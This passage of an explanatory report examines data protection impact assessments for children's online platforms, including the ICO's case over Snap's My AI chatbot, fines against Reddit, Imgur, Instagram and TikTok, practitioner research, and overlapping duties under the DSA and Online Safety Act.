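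The third version is dated the day of the ICO's demand, and the fourth is dated the day Snap sent it. These dates are a good reason for an assessor to ask for earlier versions as well as the current one, and to check what the company knew at launch. They do not prove that Snap wrote the two versions for the regulator, because the company was still adjusting the product.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally concluding that it had launched its chatbot, My AI, without an adequate DPIA. The ICO proposed to ban Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it had confirmed in writing that a new assessment complied. The ban would have shut down My AI in the UK. Snap sent the ICO a fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. On 21 May 2024, almost 15 months after the launch, the ICO decided that the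 fifth version complied with Article 35 and dropped the proposed ban.

### Four alleged failures and the fifth version

The ICO's objections followed the four elements of Article 35(7), starting with the description of the processing. The first four versions did not properly explain how Snap used people's messages, or inferences from them, to choose adverts in My AI and elsewhere on Snapchat. They also did not make clear how long Snap kept each type of data, how much sensitive data it expected to receive, or whether any of that data reached its advertising partners.

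In the fifth version, Snap described the processing step by step and explained separately how My AI answered text with text, images with text, and images with images. It listed the data that went to OpenAI and Microsoft and gave user numbers for the UK, the EU and the world. It also stated how long it kept each type of data. Snap kept metadata, such as the time of a message and the user's IP address, for 180 days, and typed messages for the lifetime of the account unless the user deleted them. The ICO reasoned that Snap could not assess the risks properly without considering these periods, but said it was making no finding on whether Snap was entitled to keep the data for so long.

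The ICO also expected Snap to discuss public concern about the technology. Its preliminary notice cited a Financial Times article on generative AI and a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By the same reasoning, the company behind the example video app would have to discuss published audits showing that similar feeds recommend self-harm videos to 13-year-olds.

The ICO was more lenient about Snap's description of its purposes. Snap listed them as providing "a personalised My AI experience", improving the service, delivering contextual adverts and providing a feature focused on safety and security. The first two closely resemble the catch-all purposes that the ICO rejects in its Children's Code guidance on profiling. Other companies would be unwise to copy them, because the ICO decided only whether Snap had described its purposes and did not test the chatbot's settings against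 the Code.

On necessity and proportionality, the regulator objected only that Snap had not considered how My AI differed from Snapchat's search function and other services that answer queries, and whether people would tell it more. Snap had called the chatbot an "AI best friend" in an internal document, and people may tell a friend things that they would not type into a search box. Snap made the comparison in the fifth version of its assessment and concluded that users were "likely if anything to be more tentative when using My AI".

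The ICO accepted that Snap had now considered the question and took no position on the answer. In the section on risks, however, Snap wrote that users aged 13 to 17 might be more inclined to overshare information with My AI. Both statements could be true if adults are cautious and teenagers are not, but then the reassuring one doesn't cover the users who most need protection. Snap could have compared samples of adults' and teenagers' messages with identifying details removed.

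In its published reasoning on necessity, the ICO did not discuss whether My AI could have worked nearly as well with fewer past messages or without the user's city. It was satisfied with the comparison and a statement of the lawful bases, which it did not check. A company that ran a randomised trial of feeds using less data would do far more than the ICO required of Snap.

The ICO took its legal standard from a 2019 High Court judgment on police use of facial recognition. A controller must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and it fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. In 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's ruling on the police force's DPIA. It found the DPIA deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that its scheme respected the right to private life. UK courts can therefore reject an assessment because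 its reasoning is wrong, even if every section is complete.

The risk assessments in the first four versions of Snap's DPIA were brief tables of one-word ratings, with no reasons given. According to the ICO's preliminary notice, Snap had not assessed the risks of targeting adverts at 13-to-17-year-olds or of processing sensitive data on a large scale. It had also overlooked the risk that teenagers would not understand how a new and complex technology used their data.

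The fifth version covered seven general risks. They included harmful or biased answers, unauthorised access to conversations, teenagers becoming isolated because they relied on My AI for emotional support, and the use of information about friends who had never chosen to talk to it. Snap rated each risk before and after its safeguards and gave reasons. It also listed alternative safeguards and explained why it had not adopted them, which the earlier versions had not done. It then assessed the risks to teenagers under each of the 15 standards of the Children's Code. The ICO's decision reports these ratings:

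| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content or adverts | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Users share special category data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

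The first three risks have the same likelihood and severity, but Snap rated two of them high and the third medium. The ICO reported the scores without commenting on the difference. Perhaps "probable" in the third row refers to users sharing sensitive data rather than to any harm that follows. If so, Snap had no separate rating for the likelihood of harm.

The fall from high to low in the second row also deserves scrutiny, because it depended on giving teenagers better information. A short notice inside the chat should work better than the terms of service that children told Ofcom they scrolled past. Snap could have checked by showing the notice to a sample of 14-year-olds and then asking them what the company does with their messages, but the ICO's decision doesn't mention such a test.

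In the last row, Snap justified the "remote" rating by stating that neither it nor Microsoft used profiling to deliver adverts within My AI. That statement covers only adverts inside the chatbot, but the decision records that Snap extracted keywords from users' messages to identify commercial intent, for adverts in My AI "and across Snap's service". Snap's justification therefore leaves open whether a teenager who asked My AI about acne would later see adverts for skin cream elsewhere on Snapchat.

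The final objections concerned the safeguards. Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for 13-to-17-year-olds, but the two versions of the assessment it completed before opening My AI to everyone contained no extra measures for that age group. It also claimed that its policies on limiting data effectively eliminated the risk of someone tracking users' conversations, but did not say what those policies were.

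The first three versions of Snap's DPIA for My AI listed as a safeguard a notice that told first-time users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved this warning to a support page without explaining why, although there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. The ICO compared the DPIA with what users saw and found that the two no longer matched.

The fifth version added measures for teenagers. Snap would use the lower of a user's stated and estimated ages to make answers suitable for teenagers, tell teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer, show parents whether their child was using My AI, and make the chatbot refuse to write school essays. Snap also planned to restore the warning, but the new notice did not reach iPhones until 18 December and Android phones until 22 December, about a month after the date of the DPIA.

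### A high risk recorded by mistake

In each of the first four versions of its My AI assessment, Snap rated the overall risk to 13-to-17-year-olds as high. It also rated the risk left after its safeguards as high and marked it "accepted". If those ratings were right, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching My AI, but it did not.

Snap replied that the recorded risk ratings were wrong. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had met between 22 and 24 February 2023 and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk to medium. According to the executive, Snap recorded this incorrectly in the first version of the assessment and repeated the mistake in the next three "without anyone in the team noticing". The ICO observed that Snap had described its process inconsistently, and that an important error had remained through four versions despite a process Snap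 called "careful, thorough and rigorous". But it accepted the explanation and found no failure to consult.

The explanation is believable, because people often copy a table from one version of a document to the next. But it means nobody responsible for My AI noticed the entry that determined whether Snap could launch it without consulting the regulator. On this point, the ICO cites Snap's representations and the witness statement, both produced after the investigation began, but no minutes from the February meetings. A company can avoid this problem by recording who set each score, when, and on what evidence.

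If a regulator readily accepts clerical error as an explanation, companies have less reason to take care over the residual risk, but if it never does, a clerical error could stop a product. The ICO could have accepted the explanation and still ruled on whether the first four versions of the assessment met the law's standard. It imposed no fine, and its decision covers compliance only as of 22 November 2023, so there is no final ruling on the nearly nine months in which teenagers used My AI before the fifth version existed.

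### What the ICO left undecided

The ICO ruled on Snap's assessment of My AI and stated that it had not examined whether the chatbot complied with data protection law more generally. It was also careful not to endorse Snap's conclusions about how people behave or what they expect. The decision is therefore not proof that the chatbot is safe or lawful.

The investigation did include some evidence about how My AI worked in practice. For example, the ICO cited Snap's daily log of problems with the chatbot's answers from April to June 2023 when it noted that Snap was processing data on users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. But the decision describes no systematic test of the claims on which the fifth version depended. An assessor could test several of them:

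| Snap's claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| My AI gives 13-to-17-year-olds age-appropriate answers on subjects such as alcohol | Ask the same questions from accounts registered as 15 and 25, and have reviewers rate the answers without knowing the age |
| My AI uses the lower of the stated and estimated ages | Inspect what Snap sends to OpenAI for accounts where the two ages differ |
| My AI refuses to write essays | Request essays on many subjects and in many different ways |
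| Snap does not collect data for My AI from a user's other activity on Snapchat | Compare the data sent for two accounts with different activity but identical chats |

Anyone with a few phones could carry out the first and third tests, but the others require access to Snap's systems. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the assessor should repeat each question and vary the wording. If My AI refused all 300 of a set of independent, randomly chosen requests for essays, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that it would comply with fewer than about 1% of such requests. That figure would not apply to a pupil who kept rephrasing a request until it worked, so some tests should also keep rephrasing refused requests.

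### Fines for missing assessments

The ICO had no relevant assessment to examine in the Reddit case. Its *Reddit, Inc* (2026) records a penalty of £14,472,500 for using the data of under-13s without a lawful basis and for not carrying out a DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026) describes the missing DPIA as one "focusing on the risks of using children's personal information". A general DPIA that barely mentioned children would therefore not have been enough, since Reddit allowed 13-to-17-year-olds to use the platform.

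The ICO estimated that 537,000 children used Reddit in the UK in 2024, as reported by Leiu, so the fine amounts to about £27 per child. Other companies could not use this figure to predict their own fines, because the ICO based the fine on the potential harm, how long the failings lasted and Reddit's global turnover, as well as the number of children affected.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, the ICO noted that Reddit used children's data to determine what appeared in their feeds and to monitor and analyse their activity. The ICO found a high risk that children would see harmful content, including pornography and posts about suicide, self-harm, drugs and eating disorders. This supports treating a personalised feed as processing that needs a child-focused DPIA. But Reddit had not written an account of the risks to children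 for the years before 2025, so the ICO could not compare the feed with one.

Reddit appealed on 1 April 2026, and the tribunal scheduled a hearing for March 2027. On 4 December the ICO announced that Reddit had withdrawn its appeal, which made the fine final (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Reddit said it still disagreed with the decision but wanted to put the matter behind it (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). The tribunal will therefore not rule on the ICO's reasoning, which another platform could still challenge.

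The ICO has published more about how it calculated a much smaller fine. MediaLab, a US company, owns the image-sharing site Imgur, which in early 2021 was the eleventh most used site or app for watching online videos among UK children. Its terms allowed under-13s to use the site under parental supervision, but it did not check ages or have any means of obtaining parents' consent. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc. under Section 155(1) Data Protection Act 2018* (2026) divides the fine as follows:

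| Failure | Children concerned | Proposed in September 2025 | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawful basis | Under 13 | £262,500 | £165,375 |
| No DPIA | Under 18 | £130,500 | £82,215 |
| Total | | £393,000 | £247,590 |

Both parts of MediaLab's fine fell by 37% between the proposal and the final decision, so the missing DPIA accounted for a third of the total in both. The ICO dated the breach from September 2021, when MediaLab bought Imgur, to September 2025. Over those four years, the fine for the missing DPIA comes to about £56 a day. The fine partly reflects MediaLab's turnover, which the ICO redacted from the public notice. UK law caps fines for breaching Article 35 at £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for having no lawful basis is about twice that.

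The example app does not admit under-13s, but even if it kept every one of them out, it could still be fined for having no DPIA, because the second failure in the MediaLab notice concerned everyone under 18. The ICO also excluded some uses of data from its findings, including those needed to remove under-13s, detect abuse or comply with the law. That gives a company another reason to keep its age model separate from its recommendation feed.

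MediaLab's response shows the limits of a fine. It blocked UK users from Imgur on 30 September 2025, less than three weeks after the ICO proposed the penalty, and promised to complete a child-focused DPIA before any relaunch. The block removed the risk to UK children but also any benefit they got from the site, and the case did not produce a DPIA that others could learn from.

### Instagram and TikTok in Ireland

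Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest platforms for the whole EU, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2022 it fined Meta €405 million over Instagram. Instagram had publicly displayed the email addresses or phone numbers of teenagers who switched to business accounts, and had made teenagers' personal accounts public by default. The regulator found that Meta had breached Article 35(1) by not carrying out a legally required DPIA, and had also breached the rules on lawful basis, transparency and default settings.

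A year later, the same regulator fined TikTok €345 million over its treatment of children in the second half of 2020. The regulator examined accounts that were public by default, a pairing feature that let an adult link to a teenager's account without TikTok checking that the adult was a parent or guardian, the information TikTok gave to children, and age checks. It found breaches of the rules on fairness, transparency, security, data minimisation and data protection by design, but not of Article 35.

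Both Irish decisions mainly concern what a platform reveals about teenagers to other people, so they are little help in assessing a feed. But the Instagram case shows that a simple setting can require a DPIA even when no algorithm makes predictions. If the example app let strangers see which videos a 13-year-old had liked, its DPIA would have to cover that setting as well as the ranking model.

### Evidence that enforcement changes platforms

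Most of the ICO's work with platforms does not end in fines, and the ICO has tried to measure the effect of that work. In November 2025, its economists published an interim review of the first year of its children's strategy. The ICO had used the equivalent of about 22 full-time staff on the strategy and engaged with 32 platforms, eight of which had since improved their practices. The improvements affected at least 747,000 UK children aged 3 to 17, or about 6% of that age group, including 13% of 13-to-17-year-olds. The review estimated that planned changes could raise the total to as many as 3 million child users, but this counts some children more than once because they use several platforms.

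It is less certain whether the ICO caused these changes. ICO staff were fairly confident that it had at least contributed to most of them. Of the three platforms the reviewers interviewed, two confirmed that the ICO's work had partly or fully led to a change, and it had influenced a decision at the third. But companies have many reasons to change their settings, including new laws and bad publicity, and they may want to please a regulator that interviews them. The reviewers acknowledge that their evidence is limited, and the ICO plans to commission outside research for the final version.

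It is also hard to judge from these results whether enforcement improves recommendations. Two of the strategy's six focus areas concern recommender systems, and the ICO had not yet secured any changes in either by the end of May 2025. The early improvements therefore probably came mostly from other areas, such as private profiles and location settings. The review counts the children affected by a change, but does not measure how much safer they are or whether the platforms' DPIAs became more accurate.

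### The inquiry into TikTok's recommendations

UK and Irish regulators have punished companies for having no DPIA, and the ICO made Snap write a much fuller one. But neither country's regulator appears to have published a decision that tests a recommender system's results against the claims in its DPIA. A company can therefore expect regulatory action if its DPIA is missing or obviously lacks detail, but it has little reason yet to expect a regulator to check a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 videos shown to teenagers are harmful".

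In March 2025 the ICO announced that it was investigating how TikTok uses the personal data of 13-to-17-year-olds to recommend content. It issued an information notice, a formal demand for details of the recommender systems, and TikTok appealed. The ICO was still contesting the appeal in December 2025 and could not continue the inquiry in the meantime.

TikTok was also contesting an older fine of £12.7 million, which the ICO imposed in April 2023 over TikTok's treatment of under-13s between May 2018 and July 2020. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal rejects Tiktok appeal about ICO penalty notice* (2025) lists breaches of the rules on fairness and lawfulness, parental consent and the information companies must give people, but none of Article 35. The ICO had earlier proposed a finding on special category data but dropped that part of the investigation to focus on other issues, so it missed a chance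 to clarify how a video platform should treat sensitive information about its users.

TikTok mainly argued that the ICO had no power to impose the fine. UK law gives extra protection to processing for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes, and TikTok said it processed users' data for artistic purposes. Snap had also cited an exemption for such purposes in its fifth DPIA, but the ICO did not assess that claim. If TikTok's argument had succeeded, regulators might have found it much harder to act against any platform built on users' videos and posts. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the argument in 2025, and Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal did the same in August 2026.

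TikTok dropped both appeals in September 2026, according to Lrytas' *„TikTok“ Jungtinėje Karalystėje turės sumokėti 12,7 mln. svarų baudą* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. It must now pay the fine, and the obstacle to the inquiry into its recommendations is gone. In The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026), the company says that it disagrees with the 2023 decision and that the decision does not reflect its current safety measures. As with Reddit, no tribunal will now rule on the substance of the ICO's findings.

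With the information it demanded, the ICO could go further than it did with Snap. It could check whether TikTok's DPIA lists the signals and inferred data the feed uses, and whether TikTok has shown that it needs them. It could then ask for records of what a random sample of 13-to-17-year-olds saw, including how unevenly harmful videos were spread among them, and compare the results with TikTok's own risk scores. Researchers with test accounts cannot do this. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry.

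## Where the method falls short

Outsiders can rarely read a company's DPIA, so researchers have mainly studied the quality of DPIAs by asking the people who write them.

### Research on DPIAs in practice

Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025 for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026). Twelve had no explicit criterion for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. Eleven said organisations rarely or never involved the people whose data were at stake, while five said organisations did. Several described assessments that began only after the main design decisions, and six said nobody reviewed the completed document. One American privacy engineer thought it was very hard to know how accurate the answers in an assessment were without testing them, and said many privacy teams had nobody with auditing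 experience.

*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same spring, found a similar pattern among 29 practitioners, most of whom worked in large organisations. Nearly half reported teams of only two to four people, and 90% relied on text templates. Only 17% had a representative of the affected people on the team, and only 14% had an outside company that processed the data.

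The two studies agree closely on how seldom organisations involve the people affected, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent studies. Both research teams included staff of Karlstad University in Sweden and recruited through professional networks in the same months, so some people may have taken part in both. The samples are also small. Even if the 26 interviewees had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 46% without a quality criterion would be about 19 percentage points. The researchers instead began with their own contacts and asked them for more names.

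Some of these problems are old. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) compared focus groups of privacy professionals from January 2018, before the GDPR took effect, and November 2019. The later participants knew more about data protection, but few had any training in risk assessment. They found templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and the likelihood of a harm harder to judge than its impact. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a review of earlier research, found only four quantitative studies, and methodological weaknesses in the 28 qualitative ones.

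None of this research focuses on children's platforms. The interviews, survey and focus groups also do not compare products designed with a DPIA to similar products designed without one, so they cannot establish whether DPIAs make products safer.

### Do DPIAs change anything?

Edwards and Veale argued in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that a legal right to an explanation is a weak remedy for harm caused by algorithms. Few people have time to demand explanations, the answer comes after the harm, and bias may be visible only when someone looks at all the users together. A 14-year-old who asked the example app why it showed her a diet video could not learn from the answer that 2,000 other teenagers were seeing harmful videos every day. Edwards and Veale therefore wanted more attention to tools that apply while engineers are still designing a system, and they thought DPIAs could help considerably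 in producing better systems.

Critics argue that the DPIA exists to refine systems rather than stop them, and that companies would realistically consult a regulator only about very new technology or a familiar technology in a new setting. Companies also don't have to publish the result. Early drafts of the GDPR required a DPIA where processing risked embedding or reinforcing discrimination, but the final text mentions discrimination only in its recitals, whose legal force is uncertain. This matters less in practice because EU regulators have said that the "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 may include freedom from discrimination.

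One argument for DPIAs is that they require a company to make its design choices openly while they are still easy to change. Two of the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed said that they would stop a project or block an activity if the risks were too high, which goes further than Edwards and Veale expected. But the interviewees were describing the value of their own work, and the benefits they mentioned most often were compliance and governance, followed by a better view of what was going on inside the organisation.

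There is better evidence for the other claim, that a DPIA leaves a record a regulator can use. Because Snap had to write down its reasoning about My AI, the ICO could trace how that reasoning had changed. Even a poor DPIA records what the company said about its system on a particular date, which makes it harder for the company to give a different account later.

An assessor can ask which features the company changed or dropped because of the DPIA. If the company can't name any for a feed that 200,000 teenagers use, the DPIA was probably only paperwork.

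### Limits that better practice could reduce

A DPIA describes a system at one moment, and some organisations launch the system before the assessment is finished. England's NHS Test and Trace programme, which traced the contacts of people with Covid-19, launched on 28 May 2020 while Public Health England was still preparing the assessment, Computer Weekly reported. With AI, a DPIA completed on time can still become outdated. *Public Consultation Submission* (2026), an independent practitioner's response to the EDPB's consultation, points out that a model's outputs and inferences can change the risk to people even if the company collects the same data as before.

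Article 35 sets no maximum interval between reviews. *DPIA Template Public Consultation* (Spratt, 2026) notes that the French and Slovenian regulators are unusual in setting a three-year maximum. The example app retrains its models every week, so it could go through about 156 versions between reviews, even under that limit.

Triggers for reopening the assessment help, but they can miss slow drift. Suppose each week's new model raises the rate of harmful videos by 1% of its previous level. No weekly change looks important, but the rate rises from 5 per 10,000 to 9 in 59 weeks. The company should therefore compare each model with the version that the DPIA assessed, as well as with last week's. The practitioner's submission also proposes recording the date and version of every change to a safeguard, and automating part of the review. Automatic checks can compare rates every night, but someone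 still has to decide whether a new rate is acceptable.

A harder problem is that Article 35 sets no pass mark and prescribes no metric, so a company can score its risks on its own scale and declare the result acceptable. The EDPB's draft template has a field for data quality, but *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Public Consultation on the Template DPIA* (2026), another response, asks whether controllers should use it to explain how they measure quality or to state whether the quality is high.

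A single pass mark could be worse than none. If regulators accepted anything below 10 harmful videos per 10,000, the example app's full-history feed would pass with 9, even though its 2,000 most exposed teenagers see 4.5 such videos a day. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues argue that once lawmakers write vulnerability into rules, organisations tend to reduce it to thresholds and checklists, although some children are far more exposed to harm than others.

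Regulators could instead prescribe what companies report, such as median and 99th-percentile exposure for each age band, without prescribing how to judge the figures. That would at least let them compare two apps. d.pia.lab (2026), a research group on impact assessment in Brussels, asks the European Data Protection Board for more practical criteria for severity, likelihood, acceptable risk and less intrusive alternatives. In the meantime, regulators can reject a plainly inadequate answer without a numerical benchmark. In a case Spratt cites, Greece's regulator called the telecoms company Cosmote's account of proportionality "insubstantial and missing any justification".

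A company that uses a supplier's model has to assess the risks but may know little about the model. Spratt found widespread confusion over the role of Google and Apple in Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, and over whether national DPIAs should cover what the two companies did. One professional whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed said that suppliers often keep their own assessments vague on purpose. Another said that very large suppliers provide assessments that save their clients a lot of time.

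A company can still measure the outputs of a model it cannot inspect, for example by counting how many 15-year-olds an age model treats as adults. Buyers can also share the work. A Dutch adviser in the same study carries out "umbrella" DPIAs of cloud services that are not for any one client, and has used the bargaining power of institutions to win audit rights. Independent auditors could then check, for example, whether a supplier deleted data when it had agreed to.

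Children's platforms that buy the same face-based age model could pool their test results. Suppose the model treats 20% of teenagers in a small ethnic group as adults, and five companies can each recruit 100 volunteers from that group. Each company alone would measure the error rate to within about 8 percentage points, but pooling the results would narrow that to 3.5 points. A supplier would also find it harder to ignore five customers than one. If the model judged age from behaviour instead, one platform's results would apply less well to another, because teenagers behave differently on different apps.

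Contracts are important because the law requires only some suppliers to help with a DPIA. A supplier that processes personal data on a company's behalf has to help, but one that sells a model to run on the company's own servers, and never receives users' data, may have no such duty.

### Criticism of the EDPB's template

Because so many organisations work from templates, a better template could improve many DPIAs at once. The EDPB's draft is voluntary, but the European Banking Federation expects that it could have significant practical influence once national regulators follow it (EBF, 2026).

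Respondents disagreed about whether the draft demands too much or too little. IAB Europe's *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), from the digital advertising industry, calls the draft too complex for many organisations. In *Response to the public consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026), the data protection officers of the European Parliament and five other EU bodies want more precise questions about necessity and proportionality, including which alternatives the controller considered and why it rejected them. They also want clear definitions of the risk scales.

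Both complaints can be fair, since a dental practice and a video app might use the same form. The practitioner's submission suggests that small organisations could treat the template as guidance, while large automated services should map the whole path of the data. In one example, a platform sets a retention period for its app, but copies of the same data remain in its logging systems. A map might reveal those copies, while a written list of safeguards would not. Complexity is a weak reason for a company to avoid making the map, since it already maintains a system far more complicated than the map would be.

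The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that Peter Craddock, a technology lawyer, thinks the draft has little operational use because it lists the GDPR's principles without explaining what they mean in practice. He also objects that it seems to make a DPIA compulsory when processing meets only one of the regulators' nine criteria, rather than the usual two. This change would make little difference to a children's platform.

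Scope is a more important problem. The draft has a question about what the controller has left out of the assessment, but gives no help in deciding what to include. Spratt describes a DPIA by Toyota Bank in Poland that covered issuing loans but not the customer profiling involved. The Polish regulator found a breach of Article 35. The operator of a video app could make the same mistake by assessing how it delivers videos and treating the ranking model as a separate project. Spratt wants controllers to identify every operation involved in the processing, including those of suppliers and platform providers, and to justify each exclusion. He also wants a section on reviewing the DPIA, because the draft presents it as a one-off exercise.

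*Proposal to add a conditional AI-specific subsection to the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026) recommends extra questions for controllers that use AI. Those questions would be a sensible place to cover inferred data and ranking weights. But CEDPO told the EDPB that a template's value depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis. A researcher in the study by Wairimu and colleagues similarly said that a good template can ensure that somebody enters a legal basis for the processing, but not that the legal basis is correct.

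### Limits built into the law

Under Article 35, each company judges its own plans. Moniz (2026), in *DPIAs' role in fundamental rights governance*, describes controllers as quasi-judicial actors who decide conflicts between fundamental rights. The example app's owner would have a financial interest in its decision, since it earns money from the adverts it shows to teenagers. Spratt describes a real case in which a Hungarian bank used AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls and considered proportionality only from its own point of view. Hungary's regulator rejected that approach as unfit for purpose.

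Self-assessment is reasonable because the company knows its system best and can change the design before any child uses it, while no regulator could examine every new feed in advance. A careful company can add some independence by having an outside expert review the work, or by assigning the risk scoring to people whose pay does not depend on viewing time. But the company still chooses the expert and decides what to do with the advice. Removing that control would take a law requiring independent audits.

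Self-assessment depends on a credible chance that a regulator will check. Seven of the 26 professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed complained of weak enforcement. 5Rights' *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* calls the ICO's enforcement of the Children's Code piecemeal and says that no service has achieved full compliance. But the ICO update that 5Rights relies on shows only that the regulator has not yet confirmed any service as fully compliant. Some services may meet all 15 of the Code's standards without anyone having checked every one.

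The law also lets companies keep their DPIAs private, and most do. Wairimu and colleagues discussed outside publication with 21 interviewees, and only five said they published theirs. Some of the others cited confidentiality, and one feared that too much detail would help attackers.

Publishing a DPIA lets outsiders check its reasoning, which can be valuable even when the document is bad. In 2020 NHSX, the technology unit of England's health service, published the DPIA for the Isle of Wight trial of its contact-tracing app. *Analysis of the NHSX Contact Tracing App* identified faults in the document, including that it wrongly described personal data as anonymous, so that NHSX could correct them before it published the next version.

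The EU bodies' data protection officers suggest marking which parts of the form are suitable for publication, to protect sensitive details, and d.pia.lab proposes public repositories of results. But voluntary publication puts companies that report honestly at a disadvantage. If the example app reported that its most exposed teenagers saw 135 harmful videos a month, it would make headlines, while a competitor that published nothing would not. Only a general duty to publish would remove that disadvantage. Some companies might then write blander documents, so regulators would still need to see the full version and check that the public one matched it.

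A third legal limit is that the duty to carry out an assessment applies only to the processing of personal data. Edwards and Veale give the example of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian after processing only information about traffic and the road. Data protection law might not cover that decision. A video app could likewise recommend a dangerous clip simply because it is popular with everyone. Without any profiling, the example app would still show teenagers 8,000 harmful videos a day, 44% of the number on its full-history feed. Endless scrolling can also keep a child awake without a profile.

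Nearly every app with accounts uses some personal data, which narrows the gap. The example app needs a date of birth to apply its teenage settings, so the company can record in its DPIA what happens when those settings fail. Comparing feeds with and without profiling also shows how much of the harm comes from the catalogue. The company can use the DPIA to refer those 8,000 videos to its safety team, but the duty to deal with them has to come mainly from other laws.

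Effects that build up across several apps are harder still to record. A girl might use three video apps, each of which shows her at most five diet clips a day and makes her take a ten-minute break every hour. She can still see 15 diet clips a day, and she can spend each break on another app. All three DPIAs would describe their limits accurately. To enforce a combined limit, the companies would have to share data about what she watches, which would create a new privacy risk.

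Harm to children as a group raises a similar problem. Edwards and Veale argue that data protection law, which centres on individuals, deals poorly with decisions that are trivial for one person but damaging to a group. One clip about dieting may have little effect on a girl who sees it. If most girls in her school year see such clips every day, their idea of a normal body may change, and so may the way they treat a classmate who has never opened the app. Article 35 refers to risks to "natural persons", which is broad enough to include the classmate, but the company has no data about her and no obvious way to measure the effect.

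Researchers could study both problems by asking whole classes to donate their viewing histories from every app they use and surveying the pupils who use none. Article 35 does not require any one company to pay for such a study.

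## Other risk assessments the same platforms must carry out

Other laws cover some harms that a DPIA leaves out. A large video platform with teenage users in the UK and the EU may have to write two further risk assessments of the same feed. Some organisations also assess AI systems under the EU's AI Act or voluntarily assess effects on children's rights.

| Assessment | Who must do it | Which harms it covers | Who checks it | Is it published? |
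|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR) | Controllers whose processing is likely to put people at high risk | Risks to people's rights and freedoms from the use of personal data | Mostly the company itself; the regulator if it asks, or if a high risk remains | Only if the company chooses |
| Systemic risk assessment and audit (EU Digital Services Act) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, minors and wellbeing | An independent auditor every year, and the European Commission | Yes, without confidential details |
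| Children's risk assessment (UK Online Safety Act) | Search services and services with user-generated content that children are likely to use | Harm from content such as pornography, self-harm, eating disorders, bullying and dangerous stunts | Ofcom | A summary, for services in the top category |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act) | Public bodies and providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI; some lenders and insurers | Harm to any fundamental right of the people affected | The organisation sends the results to a national authority | A summary, for public bodies |
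| Child rights impact assessment | Usually nobody, because it is voluntary | Good and bad effects on every right in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child | Whoever the company invites | Only if the company chooses |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) does the most to reduce a company's control over its own assessment. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* explains that the largest platforms must look for systemic risks in the design and functioning of their services, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. They must also pay for an outside audit and publish the results. The duty to look for risks applies even when no personal data is used, so it covers a dangerous clip that a feed recommends to everyone because it is popular. However, an audit's value depends on what it tests, and YouTube's auditors gave no figure for how accurately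 the platform separates minors from adults.

With a million monthly users, the example app is far below the DSA's threshold. However, Article 28 requires all but small businesses to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors on platforms that minors can access. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest ways to do this, including turning off autoplay (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They also call for a review of the risks to minors, and for feeds that rely more on the preferences children state and less on their behaviour. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them will need another way to show that it complies with Article 28.

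The Online Safety Act also covers harm that does not come from profiling. A service first assesses whether children can access it and, according to Addleshaw Goddard, must assume they can unless it has highly effective age checks. It then assesses the risk from harmful content for each age group, including how its algorithms spread that content and how features such as autoplay affect the time children spend on the service. This assessment covers the 8,000 harmful videos a day that the example app would show teenagers without profiling. It is less suited to the sleep a teenager loses watching harmless football clips, because the Act is mainly about content.

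The AI Act's assessment would rarely apply to a private video app. It is more relevant to a state school that uses AI to grade pupils. The school would have to consider rights such as education and non-discrimination as well as privacy, but it can start from its DPIA and add whatever is missing. The Commission has proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI, so the school should check which date now applies.

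A voluntary child rights impact assessment can be broader than any of these. It could cover children who don't use the app but are treated differently by classmates because of it, and it could give as much attention to the information and friendships children gain as to the harms. But when the assessment is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to do one. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged governments to require companies to carry out these assessments and publish them.

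None of these assessments accounts well for a girl who sees five diet clips on each of three apps, because each company assesses only its own service. The Commission and Ofcom can at least compare several companies' findings.

### Using the same evidence twice

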